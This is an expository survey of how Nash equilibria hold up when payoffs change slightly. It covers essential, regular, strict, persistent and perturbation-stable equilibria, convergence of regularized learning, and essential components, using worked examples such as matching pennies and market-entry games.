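A regular game has finitely many equilibria. If it had infinitely many, they would accumulate at some point, and that point would also be an equilibrium. It would then have other equilibria arbitrarily close to it, which the implicit function theorem rules out.

The number of equilibria is also odd, as Robert Wilson had shown in 1971. Harsanyi's new proof puts weight $1-t$ on each player's original payoff and weight $t$ on the sum of the logarithms of the player's probabilities, which rewards mixing. At $t = 1$, the only equilibrium is for every player to give all their strategies equal probability. As $t$ falls to 0, a path leads from that point to one equilibrium of the original game. Other paths join the remaining equilibria in pairs, so the total is odd.

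A coordination game shows the paths explicitly. Both players receive 1 at (T, L), 1/2 at (B, R) and 0 elsewhere. Along the solutions in which both use their first strategy with the same probability $x$, Harsanyi's equation becomes

$$\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{x(1-x)(3x-1)}{2(2x-1)}.$$

The right side is positive for $x$ between 1/2 and 1, which gives the path from even mixing to (T, L). It is also positive for $x$ between 0 and 1/3, which gives an arc joining (B, R) to the mixed equilibrium at $x = 1/3$. This arc exists only for $t$ up to about 0.05. Between 1/3 and 1/2 the right side is negative, so there are no solutions of this kind.

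A game with an even number of equilibria is therefore irregular. Nash's example has two, and the small changes considered earlier left it with either one or three. An irregular game can also have an odd number of equilibria. Viossat's three-by-three game has three, two of which are irregular.

### Essential, regular and quasi-strict equilibria

In two-player games, these properties coincide for isolated equilibria, which have no other equilibria nearby. *Regularity and Stability of Equilibrium Points of Bimatrix Games* proves that such an equilibrium is "stable", meaning essential, if and only if it is "regular". Here "regular" has to mean quasi-strict rather than "has a nonsingular Jacobian", because the paper also proves that every two-player game with a convex set of equilibria has a regular equilibrium. A game with constant payoffs has a convex set of equilibria, but none of them has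 a nonsingular Jacobian.

The two meanings agree for isolated equilibria because the indifference conditions of a two-player game are linear. If the Jacobian were singular at a quasi-strict equilibrium, the indifference conditions would all hold along some line through it, and nearby points on that line would also be equilibria, so the equilibrium would not be isolated. Isolation is needed because the even mixture in the one-player tie between A and B is quasi-strict but neither regular nor essential.

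With three players, an isolated equilibrium can be essential without being regular. One example is (T, L, West) in Solan's game when $\eta = 0$. All three rows of the Jacobian vanish there, so the linear approximation cannot determine how the equilibrium moves.

| Equilibrium | Strict | Regular | Quasi-strict | Essential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (T, L) in Nash's example | yes | yes | yes | yes |
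| Even mixing in matching pennies | no | yes | yes | yes |
| (T, L, West) in Solan's game | no | no | no | yes |
| Even mixing between two tied actions | no | no | yes | no |
| (B, R) in Nash's example | no | no | no | no |

Solan's game has no quasi-strict equilibrium, but *Bimatrix games have quasi-strict equilibria* (1999) proves that every two-player game has at least one. The ordinary Jacobian fails at equilibria with unused best replies, so *Strongly Stable Equilibrium Points of N-Person Noncooperative Games* uses a piecewise smooth map. An equilibrium is strongly stable exactly when the Jacobian of that map satisfies a nonsingularity condition.

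### Games derived from trees

In many games in economics, players move in sequence. Game theorists draw such a game as a tree, called its extensive form, with payoffs at the ends of the branches. To turn the tree into a payoff table, they list each player's plans for the whole tree. Two plans that differ only at a point the play never reaches lead to the same end of the tree, so they give the same payoffs.

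Suppose that Player 1 decides whether to enter a market, and Player 2, the incumbent, responds to entry by accommodating or fighting.

| | Accommodate | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **In** | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

If Player 1 stays out, Player 2's plan makes no difference, so the two cells in the top row are identical. The tree has three ends and six payoffs, while the table has eight. Tables from this tree therefore fill a six-dimensional part of an eight-dimensional space. That part has measure zero, so every one of these tables could be an exception to Harsanyi's theorem.

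They are exceptions for all tree payoffs close to these. (In, Accommodate) is a strict equilibrium. Player 1 has no reason to enter if Player 2 plans to fight with probability at least 1/2, so every such plan together with Out is also an equilibrium. Small changes to the six payoffs at the ends of the tree move this threshold slightly but still leave infinitely many equilibria with Out, none of them regular. Van Damme warns that Harsanyi's theorem may be of limited value for games that start from a tree, because any nontrivial tree produces a table with such ties.

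Whether these equilibria survive small payoff errors depends on where the errors can occur. The equilibria with Out all give Fight positive probability. Because Fight is weakly dominated, they are not essential in Wu and Jiang's sense. They disappear if planning to fight slightly lowers Player 2's payoff even when nobody enters, which makes the two cells in the top row differ. If the errors affect only the payoffs at the ends of the tree, the changed game has an equilibrium near each of these equilibria, even though they all rest on a threat that Player 2 would not want to carry out.

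Theorists who study game trees therefore fix the tree and ask what holds for almost all payoffs at its ends. *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive form Games* (2024) and *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) both study this class of games. Huttegger argues in *On the Relation Between Games in Extensive Form and Games in Strategic Form* that typical games from trees have equilibrium structures that give them different evolutionary dynamics from those of typical payoff tables.

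## When the same profile must remain an equilibrium in every nearby game

In matching pennies, a small payoff error moves the equilibrium slightly. This hardly matters to an analyst who wants a rough prediction, but it matters more to a designer who must fix each player's strategy in advance, because after the error the players would gain by deviating from those strategies. The designer needs an equilibrium that remains an equilibrium in every game close enough to the original, which Lotidis and colleagues call strategically robust. A shorter name is *persistent*, but this is unrelated to the "persistent equilibrium" that Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet defined in 1984.

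Let $d$ stand for the distance between games and also for the distance between profiles. An equilibrium $s$ of $g$ is essential if

$$\forall \varepsilon>0\;\; \exists \delta>0\;\; \forall g' \text{ with } d(g,g')<\delta\;\; \exists s'\in E(g'):\; d(s,s')<\varepsilon,$$

and persistent if

$$\exists \delta>0\;\; \forall g' \text{ with } d(g,g')<\delta:\; s\in E(g').$$

The lower condition has no tolerance $\varepsilon$ and requires $s$ itself, rather than some nearby $s'$, to be an equilibrium of every nearby game. Every persistent equilibrium is essential, because $s' = s$ satisfies the upper condition with the same $\delta$ for every $\varepsilon$.

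Because the definition has no $\varepsilon$, each persistent equilibrium has a single largest $\delta$, which measures how much error it can tolerate. *On stability of Nash equilibrium situations and Pareto optimal situations* (Emelichev and Bukhtoyarov, 2003) studies this "stability radius" for finite games with linear payoffs. *Stability kernel in finite games with perturbed payoffs* (Emelichev and Nikulin, 2022) extends this work to players who form coalitions, with Nash equilibrium as the case in which every player acts alone.

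### Finite games: exactly the strict equilibria

In a finite game, the persistent equilibria are the strict ones. We already know that strict equilibria are persistent, since a strict equilibrium remains an equilibrium when every payoff changes by less than $m/2$, where $m$ is the smallest loss from a unilateral deviation. The stability radius is exactly $m/2$, because the deviation with loss $m$ becomes profitable if the deviator's equilibrium payoff falls by slightly more than $m/2$ and the payoff from deviating rises by the same amount.

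For the other half, suppose that $s$ is an equilibrium but not a strict one. Then some player $i$ has a pure strategy $a$ that earns as much as $s_i$ without being the same strategy. Either $a$ is an unused best reply, or the player is mixing and $a$ is one of the strategies in the mixture. Now give the player a bonus of $\delta > 0$ for choosing $a$, whatever the others do. Switching to $a$ earns the full bonus, while staying with $s_i$ earns it only with probability $s_i(a)$, which is less than 1. The switch therefore gains

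$$\delta\,\bigl(1 - s_i(a)\bigr) > 0,$$

and $s$ is not an equilibrium of the new game, however small $\delta$ is.

No equilibrium in which a player mixes is persistent. The equilibrium of matching pennies is therefore essential but not persistent. Every nearby game has an equilibrium close to it, but it still fails the persistence test, as does (B, R) in Nash's example, which some nearby games leave with no equilibrium close to it.

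A persistent equilibrium may still have a tiny stability radius. *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation-Stable Games* (Balcan and Braverman, 2017) takes an example from experimental economics, a public goods game in which two players each contribute a whole number of dollars from 0 to $n-1$. Each player receives 75 cents for every dollar in the pot, so contributing a dollar costs a player 25 cents. Dividing all payoffs by $n$, to keep them on a common scale, makes this loss $1/(4n)$. The only equilibrium is for both players to contribute nothing. It is strict, with radius $1/(8n)$. For $n = 100$, payoff errors just above 0.00125 can make one player contribute a dollar. The smallest payoff difference in a game tends to shrink as the number of strategies grows, and the radius shrinks with it.

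Many games also have no persistent equilibrium. Changing each payoff in matching pennies by less than 1 leaves a game whose only equilibrium is mixed, so no game within that distance of matching pennies has a persistent equilibrium. If the eight payoffs of a two-by-two game are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, then with probability 1 each player has a single best reply to each of the opponent's pure strategies, and the sixteen possible patterns of best replies are equally likely. In two of these patterns, the best replies cycle as in matching pennies, so one game in eight has no pure equilibrium and hence no persistent one. By Harsanyi's theorem, however, all the equilibria of a game drawn this way are essential with probability 1.

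Persistent equilibria, when they exist, are useful for building examples that survive small errors. *Equilibrium payoffs in finite games* (2009) proves that for any finite set of payoff combinations there is an open set of games whose equilibrium payoffs come as close as one likes to that set. The proof adjusts a starting game by a small amount $\alpha$ so that every equilibrium of the starting game is an equilibrium of every game within $\alpha/2$ of the adjusted one. By the equivalence above, these equilibria are all strict in the adjusted game.

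### Why closeness in payoffs is not enough in continuous games

Lotidis and colleagues developed their definition for continuous games. These have finitely many players, each of whom picks a point from a compact convex set such as an interval or a disc, and the payoff functions have continuous derivatives. If the distance between two such games is measured by the largest difference in payoffs, no equilibrium is persistent. For any equilibrium of any game, Lotidis and colleagues construct arbitrarily close games in which that profile is not an equilibrium.

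A game with one player is enough to see how. Let the player choose $x$ between 0 and 1 and receive $u(x) = -x$, so that the best choice is 0. For a small $\varepsilon > 0$, the construction gives the payoff function

$$\tilde u(x) = -x - \varepsilon e^{-2x/\varepsilon}.$$

The extra term always lies between $-\varepsilon$ and 0, so the two games are at distance $\varepsilon$. But the slope of the new function is $-1 + 2e^{-2x/\varepsilon}$, which equals $+1$ at $x = 0$. The player now gains by moving to the right, up to the point where the slope is zero:

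$$x = \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\ln 2.$$

Since the new function is concave, this is its only maximum. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the best choice moves from 0 to about 0.0035, and switching to it raises the player's payoff by about 0.0015.

In the perturbed game, 0 is no longer an equilibrium, but a point close to it is. No other perturbation of the same size can move the equilibrium much farther. If $\tilde u$ is any continuous function that differs from $u$ by at most $\delta$, then $\tilde u(0) \ge -\delta$ and $\tilde u(x) \le -x + \delta$, so any $x$ above $2\delta$ is worse than 0. Every game within $\delta$ of the original therefore has its best choices within $2\delta$ of 0. Under this distance, 0 is an essential equilibrium but not a persistent one.

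The same function $u(x) = -x$ also arises from a finite game in which a player has two actions worth 0 and $-1$ and plays the worse one with probability $x$. The equilibrium $x = 0$ is strict with $m = 1$, so it persists as long as each payoff changes by less than 1/2. Changing the two payoffs still leaves a straight-line payoff function, so it cannot reproduce the effect of the exponential term, which bends the line in a tiny region next to 0.

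An equilibrium where the payoff has zero slope is even easier to upset, because the perturbation doesn't need a sharp bend. If the player receives $-(x - 1/2)^2$, the best choice is 1/2, and adding the small linear term $\varepsilon x$ moves it to $1/2 + \varepsilon/2$.

### Measuring distance by gradients

Lotidis and colleagues respond by comparing incentives directly. A player's gradient at a profile is the vector of partial derivatives of that player's payoff with respect to their own action. It points in the direction in which the payoff rises fastest. If $v(x)$ collects all the players' gradients at profile $x$ in one game and $\tilde v(x)$ does so in another, the distance between the games is

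$$\sup_{x}\, \lVert v(x) - \tilde v(x) \rVert,$$

where the norm measures the length of the difference.

In the exponential example, the slope at 0 changes from $-1$ to $+1$, so the two games remain at distance 2 however small $\varepsilon$ is. Lotidis and colleagues remark that the perturbed gradient can become "arbitrarily large" here. By their formula, it only reverses sign at the equilibrium, but that is enough to keep the games from converging as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

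Under the new distance, small changes can still displace some equilibria. The tilt $\varepsilon x$ has slope $\varepsilon$, so it is a small change under either distance, and it still displaces the equilibrium at 1/2. The main theorem on persistence identifies the equilibria that no small change of gradient can displace. We can illustrate it with two players who each choose a number between 0 and 1. The profiles fill a square, and at each profile we draw an arrow whose horizontal part is the slope of Player 1's payoff and whose vertical part is the slope of Player 2's.

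At the bottom left corner, where both players choose 0, Player 1 can only move right and Player 2 can only move up. If the arrow points down and to the left, both players lose by moving, and this remains true if the arrow turns a little. If it points straight down, Player 1 is indifferent to a very small move, and the slightest turn to the right makes that move profitable. Halfway along the bottom edge, Player 1 can move both left and right, so neither player has a reason to move only if the arrow points straight down, and any turn gives Player 1 a reason to move. Inside the square, an equilibrium requires the arrow to have length zero, so any change to the arrow gives at least one player a reason to move.

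The general statement uses the polar cone of a profile. This is the set of arrows that make an angle of at least 90 degrees with every direction in which a move is possible. An equilibrium is persistent if and only if its arrow lies in the interior of that cone. Equivalently, there is a number $m > 0$ such that

$$\langle v(x^*), z\rangle \le -m\,\lVert z\rVert$$

for every feasible direction $z$ at the equilibrium $x^*$. The left side is the rate at which the movers' payoffs change, so every move must lose at a rate of at least $m$ per unit of distance.

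The proof is similar to the one for finite games. If moving away from the equilibrium lowers a player's payoff at rate $m$, changing the gradients by less than $m$ cannot make the move profitable. But when a move in some direction causes no first-order loss, a small linear bonus for moving that way makes it profitable. For $u(x) = -x$, the rate is $m = 1$, so 0 remains an equilibrium under any perturbation that changes the slope by less than 1 everywhere.

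Persistence therefore depends on the shape of the action sets as well as on the payoffs. A disc has no corners, so a game in which a player chooses a point on a disc has no persistent equilibrium. For example, if the payoff is the horizontal coordinate of the chosen point, the best choice is the rightmost point, and tilting the payoff slightly moves the best choice a short way along the rim.

The equivalence with strictness also fails. Let a player choose $x$ between 0 and 1 and receive $-\tfrac34 x^{4/3}$. The choice $x = 0$ is better than every other, so the equilibrium is strict, but the slope $-x^{1/3}$ is zero there. Adding $\varepsilon x$ for any small $\varepsilon > 0$ moves the best choice to $\varepsilon^3$, so the equilibrium is not persistent, although the shift is only 0.001 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. This cannot happen in a finite game, because a player's expected payoff is linear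 in their own probabilities, so moving probability to a worse action lowers the payoff in proportion to the probability moved.

All these results concern local equilibria, in which no player gains by a *small* deviation. Lotidis and colleagues chose this notion because a continuous game may have no global equilibrium when payoffs are not concave, as is usual in machine learning. A persistent local equilibrium need not be global. For example, a player who receives $3x^2 - x$ has one at 0, where the payoff is 0, although choosing 1 would give 2. If every player's payoff is concave in their own action, the profile is a global equilibrium and remains one in the perturbed game, because moving a distance $r$ loses at least $mr$ and a perturbation with gradients smaller than $m$ adds less than $mr$.

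Lotidis and colleagues list several classes of games in which all but a measure-zero set have a persistent equilibrium. These include certain routing games, Cournot oligopolies whose firms have little or no power over prices, and the Markov potential games of multi-agent reinforcement learning.

### Which equilibria learning can reach

The same condition governs convergence in a family of learning algorithms called "follow the regularized leader". Each player keeps a running total of noisy estimates of their payoff gradient, and at each step plays the action that best fits the total after subtracting a penalty called the regulariser. Near a persistent equilibrium, the gradients keep pointing into the corner, so the total grows without bound in that direction and later noise cannot reverse that growth. Lotidis and colleagues prove that if play starts close enough and the steps are small enough,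 it converges to the equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as one likes, whichever regulariser the players use. This holds even if the players observe only the payoffs they receive and must estimate the gradients from them. Play converges to an interior equilibrium with probability zero, because convergence would require the running total to settle down in every direction that affects play, and each step adds fresh noise of the same typical size.

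Whether learning converges to a boundary equilibrium that is not persistent can depend on the regulariser. With the payoff $-\tfrac34 x^{4/3}$, learning converges to 0 with probability 0 under the regulariser $x\log x$ and with probability 1 under $-2\sqrt{x}$, from any starting point. Lotidis and colleagues conclude that one cannot relax persistence without losing the guarantee. Their example shows that the guarantee fails for some boundary equilibria, but leaves open whether others attract learning under every regulariser. More is known about finite games. Boone and Mertikopoulos, in *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games*, cite a series of results that only strict equilibria are stable and attracting under regularised learning. So although an essential equilibrium in mixed strategies, such as that of matching pennies, is a sound prediction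 when there are small errors in the payoffs, these algorithms would not lead the players to it.

### When new equilibria must lie near old ones

Essentiality and persistence both concern what happens to an equilibrium of the original game in nearby games. Balcan and Braverman start instead from the equilibria of the nearby games. They call a two-player game $(\varepsilon, \Delta)$-perturbation-stable if, whenever no payoff changes by more than $\varepsilon$, every equilibrium of the changed game lies within $\Delta$ of some equilibrium of the original. Old equilibria can disappear under this definition, but new ones cannot appear far from all the old ones. The distance between two mixed strategies is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, and the distance between two equilibria is the larger of the two players' distances.

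One of their examples separates all three properties. Two people each choose to stay at home or go to one of several meeting places. With two meeting places, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Home | Park | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Home** | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0 |
| **Park** | 0, 1/2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Café** | 0, 1/2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game has six equilibria. In three, both players make the same pure choice. A lone deviator loses 1/2, so these equilibria are strict and hence persistent. In two more, each player stays at home with probability 1/2 and otherwise goes to one particular place. These are regular and therefore essential, but they are not persistent, because if one player's payoff from Home rises by a small $\eta$, the other must go out with probability $1/2 + \eta$ instead. In the last, each player goes to the park or the café with equal probability, and Home would give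 the same payoff. If Player 1's payoff from Home rises by $\eta$, Player 1 will use both places only if Player 2 visits each with probability at least $1/2 + \eta$, which is impossible. The equilibrium therefore vanishes, so it is not essential.

The game as a whole is nevertheless perturbation-stable. Balcan and Braverman prove a bound which implies that if payoffs change by at most $\eta$, where $\eta$ is below 1/12, every equilibrium of the new game is within $4\eta$ of at least one of the original six.

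The proof can treat all the nearby games at once, because their equilibria have a simple description. Suppose that $s$ is an equilibrium of a game within $\varepsilon$ of $g$. Every pure strategy that a player uses in $s$ is a best reply in that game, so its payoff in $g$ is within $2\varepsilon$ of the best available. Balcan and Braverman call a profile with this property a well-supported $2\varepsilon$-equilibrium. Conversely, any such profile becomes an exact equilibrium after payoff changes of at most $\varepsilon$, which make each player's used strategies tie and lower the payoffs from the others where necessary. A game is therefore $(\varepsilon, \Delta)$-perturbation-stable exactly when all its well-supported $2\varepsilon$-equilibria lie within $\Delta$ of its equilibria.

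If an analyst's payoff estimates are accurate to within $\varepsilon$, perturbation stability guarantees that any equilibrium the real players are in lies within $\Delta$ of one on the analyst's list. Essentiality guarantees, at small enough errors, that every equilibrium on the list has a counterpart in the real game, which perturbation stability does not. Persistence also guarantees that a profile chosen in advance needs no adjustment. None of the three properties determines which equilibrium the players will choose. Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues, in *On nash-equilibria of approximation-stable games*, point out that when equilibria lie far apart, prediction may be impossible even in principle. Balcan and Braverman accordingly also define a strong version of perturbation stability, which requires all the equilibria of nearby games to lie within $\Delta$ of a single equilibrium, and the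 meeting game does not satisfy it.

Perturbation stability also makes equilibria easier to compute. In any two-player game with $n$ strategies each, there is an approximate equilibrium, with tolerance $\varepsilon$, in which each player uses a number of strategies of order $(\log n)/\varepsilon^2$, and the standard algorithm searches through all sets of that size. Balcan and Braverman show that in a perturbation-stable game without too many equilibria, a number of order

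$$\left(\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2} \log\!\left(1+\frac1\Delta\right)\log n$$

is enough, which is a large saving when $\Delta$ is small. The approximate equilibrium that the search finds also lies within $\Delta$ of an exact one. There is a limit to this advantage. If $\Delta$ may be as large as $8\varepsilon^{1/4}$, finding an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium is as hard as finding an $(8\varepsilon)^{1/4}$-equilibrium in an arbitrary game.

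By upper hemicontinuity, every finite game is perturbation-stable for any positive $\Delta$ once $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Every game is also perturbation-stable for $\Delta = 1$, since no two strategies are further apart than that. For $\Delta$ below 1, whether a game is perturbation-stable depends on the size of $\varepsilon$. Suppose that Player 1 receives 1 or 0.999 in the top row and 0.999 or 0.998 in the bottom row, and that Player 2 loses whatever Player 1 receives. The only equilibrium is top right. It is strict, and therefore persistent, but a player who deviates loses only 0.001. If the rows become 0.998, 0.999 and 0.999, 1, the only equilibrium is bottom left. Changing payoffs by at most 0.002 therefore changes both players' equilibrium strategies, so at $\varepsilon = 0.002$ the game is not perturbation-stable for any $\Delta$ below 1.

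At the other extreme, a game with constant payoffs has no essential equilibria, and therefore no persistent ones. It is still perturbation-stable with $\Delta = 0$ for every $\varepsilon$, because every profile is already an equilibrium and changing the payoffs cannot add new ones.

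## Essential sets and components, for games with no essential equilibrium

Some games have no essential equilibrium even though it is obvious how people will play them. Suppose Player 1 can enter a market or stay out, and entering gives Player 1 a lower payoff however Player 2 responds.

| | Accommodate | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **In** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 stays out, so Player 2's plan makes no difference, and Out together with any probability of fighting is an equilibrium. None of these equilibria is essential. If Player 2 gets a bonus of $\delta > 0$ for planning to accommodate, the only equilibrium left is (Out, Accommodate). If the bonus is for planning to fight, it is (Out, Fight). Every equilibrium of the original game is at distance at least 1/2 from one of these two. Yet Player 1 stays out in every equilibrium of the new game as long as each payoff changes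 by less than 1/2, so the prediction that Player 1 stays out is a robust property of the whole set of equilibria.

The one-player tie between A and B has the same structure. Neither action is better than the other, so Nash's map leaves every probability $p$ of playing A unchanged. This is the identity map on the interval from 0 to 1, which Kinoshita (1952) used in *On Essential Components of the Set of Fixed Points* as an example of a map with no essential fixed point. The nearby map $(1-\delta)p$ has only the fixed point 0, and the nearby map $p + \delta(1-p)$ has only the fixed point 1. Still, by Brouwer's theorem, every nearby map has a fixed point somewhere in the interval.

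### Essential sets

A nonempty closed set $K$ of equilibria of $g$ is essential if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a $\delta > 0$ such that every game within $\delta$ of $g$ has an equilibrium within $\varepsilon$ of some point of $K$. Hauk and Hurkens (1999), in *On Forward Induction and Evolutionary and Strategic Stability*, credit this definition to a 1963 paper by Jiang. A set with one member is essential exactly when that member is an essential equilibrium.

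Upper hemicontinuity and Nash's theorem together imply that the set of all equilibria is always essential, but this does little to predict how the players will behave. Adding equilibria to an essential set leaves it essential as long as the larger set is closed, so the small essential sets are the informative ones. A minimal essential set is an essential set that contains no smaller one.

Every essential set contains a minimal one, and McLennan (1988), in *Selected Topics in the Theory of Fixed Points*, gives a procedure for finding one. The procedure starts with any essential set and a list of open balls with rational radii, centred on a countable dense set of profiles. It goes through the list and removes each ball if what remains is still essential. The points that are never removed form an essential set, because any open set around them contains the set left after some finite number of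 steps, which is essential. This set is also minimal. If it contained a smaller essential set, some ball on the list would contain one of its points and miss the smaller set. Removing that ball would have left an essential set, so the procedure would have removed it, along with that point.

A component is a maximal connected set of equilibria. In the market game, the equilibria with Out form one component, a line segment. A finite game has finitely many components because its equilibria are the solutions of finitely many polynomial equations and weak inequalities. McLennan deduces this finiteness from Heisuke Hironaka's theorem that such a solution set can be divided into simplices, which generalize triangles to any dimension. Each component is closed, so any two are a positive distance apart.

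For games derived from trees, a component usually gives a single prediction. As McLennan recounts, David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that, for almost all payoffs at the ends of a tree, the equilibria produce only finitely many probability distributions over those ends. The distribution varies continuously with the profile, and a component is connected, so all its equilibria produce the same distribution. They differ only in what the players would do at points that play never reaches. Without such a restriction on the payoffs, a component can be useless for prediction. For example, when all payoffs are constant, the only component is the set of all profiles.

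### Why some component is always essential

Kinoshita proved his existence result for continuous maps, and it applies to games through Nash's map. A component is topologically essential if every continuous map close enough to Nash's map has a fixed point near the component. It is payoff-essential if every game close enough to the original has an equilibrium near the component.

Suppose that a continuous map $f$ from the set of profiles to itself has finitely many components of fixed points, $C_1, \dots, C_k$, and that none of them is essential. Kinoshita uses this assumption to build a continuous map with no fixed point. Choose disjoint open sets $V_i$ around the components $C_i$, each small enough that some maps arbitrarily close to $f$ have no fixed point in it. Inside each $V_i$, choose a smaller open set $W_i$ that contains $C_i$ and whose closure lies in $V_i$. All the fixed points of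 $f$ lie in the sets $W_i$, so outside them $f$ moves every point by more than some $\alpha > 0$.

For each $i$, take a map $g_i$ that is within $\alpha$ of $f$ and has no fixed point in $V_i$. Define a new map that equals $g_i$ on $W_i$, equals $f$ outside all the $V_i$, and in between is a weighted average,

$$\varphi(x) = \lambda(x)\,g_i(x) + (1-\lambda(x))\,f(x),$$

where $\lambda$ falls continuously from 1 at the edge of $W_i$ to 0 at the edge of $V_i$. The average is again a profile because the set of profiles is convex. On $W_i$ the new map has no fixed point because $g_i$ has none there. Everywhere else, $f$ moves $x$ by more than $\alpha$, while $\varphi(x)$ is less than $\alpha$ away from $f(x)$, so $\varphi(x)$ cannot equal $x$. This contradicts Brouwer's theorem, so at least one component of $f$ is essential. Kinoshita's own version also covers maps with infinitely many components,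 which he groups into finitely many open sets.

To apply this to a game $g$, let $f$ be its Nash map. Some component $C$ is then topologically essential, so for any open set $U$ around $C$ there is an $\eta > 0$ such that every map within $\eta$ of $f$ has a fixed point in $U$. A small enough payoff perturbation changes the Nash map by less than $\eta$, so the new game's Nash map has a fixed point in $U$, which is an equilibrium of that game. Hence $C$ is payoff-essential, and every finite game has at least one payoff-essential component. More generally, McLennan states that for any kind of perturbation that changes the map continuously, the perturbed map has fixed points near a topologically essential set whenever the perturbation is small enough.

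Barrett O'Neill developed the theory for maps further in *Essential Sets and Fixed Points* (1953), and Jiang applied it to games ten years later. According to McLennan, when Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens circulated their work on stable equilibria, published in 1986, Andreu Mas-Colell rediscovered essentially Kinoshita's method and used it to prove several of their results. Economists discussed the method for more than a year before anyone found Kinoshita's paper.

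### Splicing maps and splicing payoffs

For maps, minimal essential sets are always connected. Luo (2005), in *A Note on the Minimal Essential Set of Coincident Points*, proves this in a setting that includes fixed points as a special case. Suppose that a minimal essential set of $f$ consisted of two disjoint nonempty closed pieces, $K_1$ and $K_2$. Because the set is minimal, neither piece is essential by itself. So there are open sets $V_1$ and $V_2$ around the pieces, with disjoint closures, and maps $f_1$ and $f_2$ arbitrarily close to $f$, such that $f_1$ has no fixed point in $V_1$ and $f_2$ has none in $V_2$. The two maps can be spliced into one that equals $f_1$ on $V_1$, $f_2$ on $V_2$, and elsewhere an average of the two, weighted by the distances to $V_1$ and $V_2$. The spliced map is close to $f$ because $f_1$ and $f_2$ are. But it has no fixed point in $V_1$ or $V_2$, which contradicts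 the assumption that the original set is essential.

A connected minimal essential set lies within one component, and that component is then essential too. When there are finitely many components, as in a finite game, McLennan shows that the minimal essential sets of the map are exactly the essential components. No smaller part of a component will do, because small changes to the map can gather the surviving fixed points in whichever part of the component one chooses. One of McLennan's examples is the map

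$$f(x) = \max\{1/3,\ \min\{2/3,\ x\}\}$$

on the interval from 0 to 1. Its fixed points are the numbers from 1/3 to 2/3. For any $x^*$ among them and any small $\eta > 0$, the map $(1-\eta)f(x) + \eta x^*$ is close to $f$, and its only fixed point is $x^*$. An essential set must therefore contain every $x^*$ from 1/3 to 2/3.

Splicing fails for payoffs, because a finite game has only one payoff table. One cannot use the payoffs of one game near $K_1$ and those of another near $K_2$. In the one-player tie, this makes a visible difference. However the two payoffs change, at least one of the actions is still a best choice, so the set consisting of $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ is essential for payoff perturbations. Neither point is essential alone, so this set is minimal, and it isn't connected. Splicing would combine a push towards A near $p = 0$ with a push towards B near $p = 1$, as in the map

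$$p \mapsto p + \eta\left(\tfrac12 - p\right),$$

whose only fixed point is 1/2. This map is close to the identity, but it is not the Nash map of any game with one player and two actions. For that, the player would have to prefer A when likely to choose B, and B when likely to choose A, whereas in a finite game a single player's ranking of the two actions is fixed. For maps, the only essential set here is the whole interval.

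The same thing happens with two players, and Hauk and Hurkens describe a game with several minimal essential sets, each made up of three separate points. This is also why the existence proof for payoff-essential components uses maps. An attempt to build a game without equilibria from pieces of other games would fail where the pieces are joined.

Topological essentiality is stricter than payoff essentiality because it covers every small change of the map, including changes that no payoff perturbation can produce. Govindan and Wilson conjectured in 1997 that every payoff-essential component is also topologically essential, but Hauk and Hurkens found a counterexample. Every topologically essential component is payoff-essential, so a family of payoff changes that removes a component shows that the component is neither.

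### An entry game with two components

*Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive form Games* gives a game in which one such change is enough. Player 1 can choose Out, which ends the game with a payoff of 2 for each player. If Player 1 enters instead, the players move simultaneously, with Player 1 choosing L or R and Player 2 choosing ℓ or r. Player 1's choice between L and R makes no difference after Out, so the payoff table needs only three rows.

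| | ℓ | r |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **L** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **R** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Let $q$ be the probability that Player 2 plays r. Player 1 gets 2 from Out, $3(1-q)$ from L and $q$ from R. Since $q$ is at most 1, R is always worse than Out, so Player 1 never plays R in equilibrium.

If Player 1 plays L with positive probability, Player 2's only best reply is ℓ, because it earns 1 more than r against L and the same against Out. Player 1 then gets 3 from L and plays it for certain. The resulting equilibrium, (L, ℓ), forms a component by itself and is strict, since a player who deviates alone loses at least 1.

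If Player 1 plays Out for certain, Player 2 is indifferent between ℓ and r. Let $q$ be the probability that Player 2 plays r. Player 1 has no reason to enter as long as $3(1-q) \le 2$, or $q \ge 1/3$. The other component therefore consists of Out together with every strategy of Player 2 with $q \ge 1/3$.

Now we add a small $\delta > 0$ to Player 2's payoff at (Out, ℓ), so that it becomes $2+\delta$. Player 1's payoffs have not changed, so R is still worse than Out, and Player 1 uses only Out and L. Since ℓ is now strictly better than r for Player 2 against both Out and L, Player 2 plays ℓ. Player 1 replies with L, and (L, ℓ) is the only equilibrium left. It is at distance 1 from every equilibrium with Out, however small $\delta$ is, so the component with Out is not payoff-essential.

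The threat to play r is more credible than the threat to fight in the market games, which Player 2 would never want to carry out. If the part of the game after entry is treated as a game of its own, (R, r) is a strict equilibrium of it. The strategy r also isn't weakly dominated in the full table, because it earns 3 against R, so the earlier rule about weakly dominated strategies doesn't apply. However, r does become weakly dominated once R is deleted.

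Van Damme's forward induction argument also supports (L, ℓ). Player 1 gives up a guaranteed payoff of 2 by entering, and (L, ℓ) is the only equilibrium after entry that gives Player 1 more than 2. Player 2 should therefore take entry as a sign that Player 1 intends to play L. Forward induction and payoff-essentiality select the same equilibrium in this game, but they can select different ones in others. Hauk and Hurkens give examples in which the component with the outside option is payoff-essential.

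Whether small changes in the table remove the component with Out depends on which of Player 2's two payoffs in the top row is larger. If the payoff at (Out, r) is at least as large as the one at (Out, ℓ), then (Out, r) is an equilibrium regardless of other small changes. Errors confined to the ends of the tree leave these two payoffs equal, so they never remove the component, as in the earlier market game.

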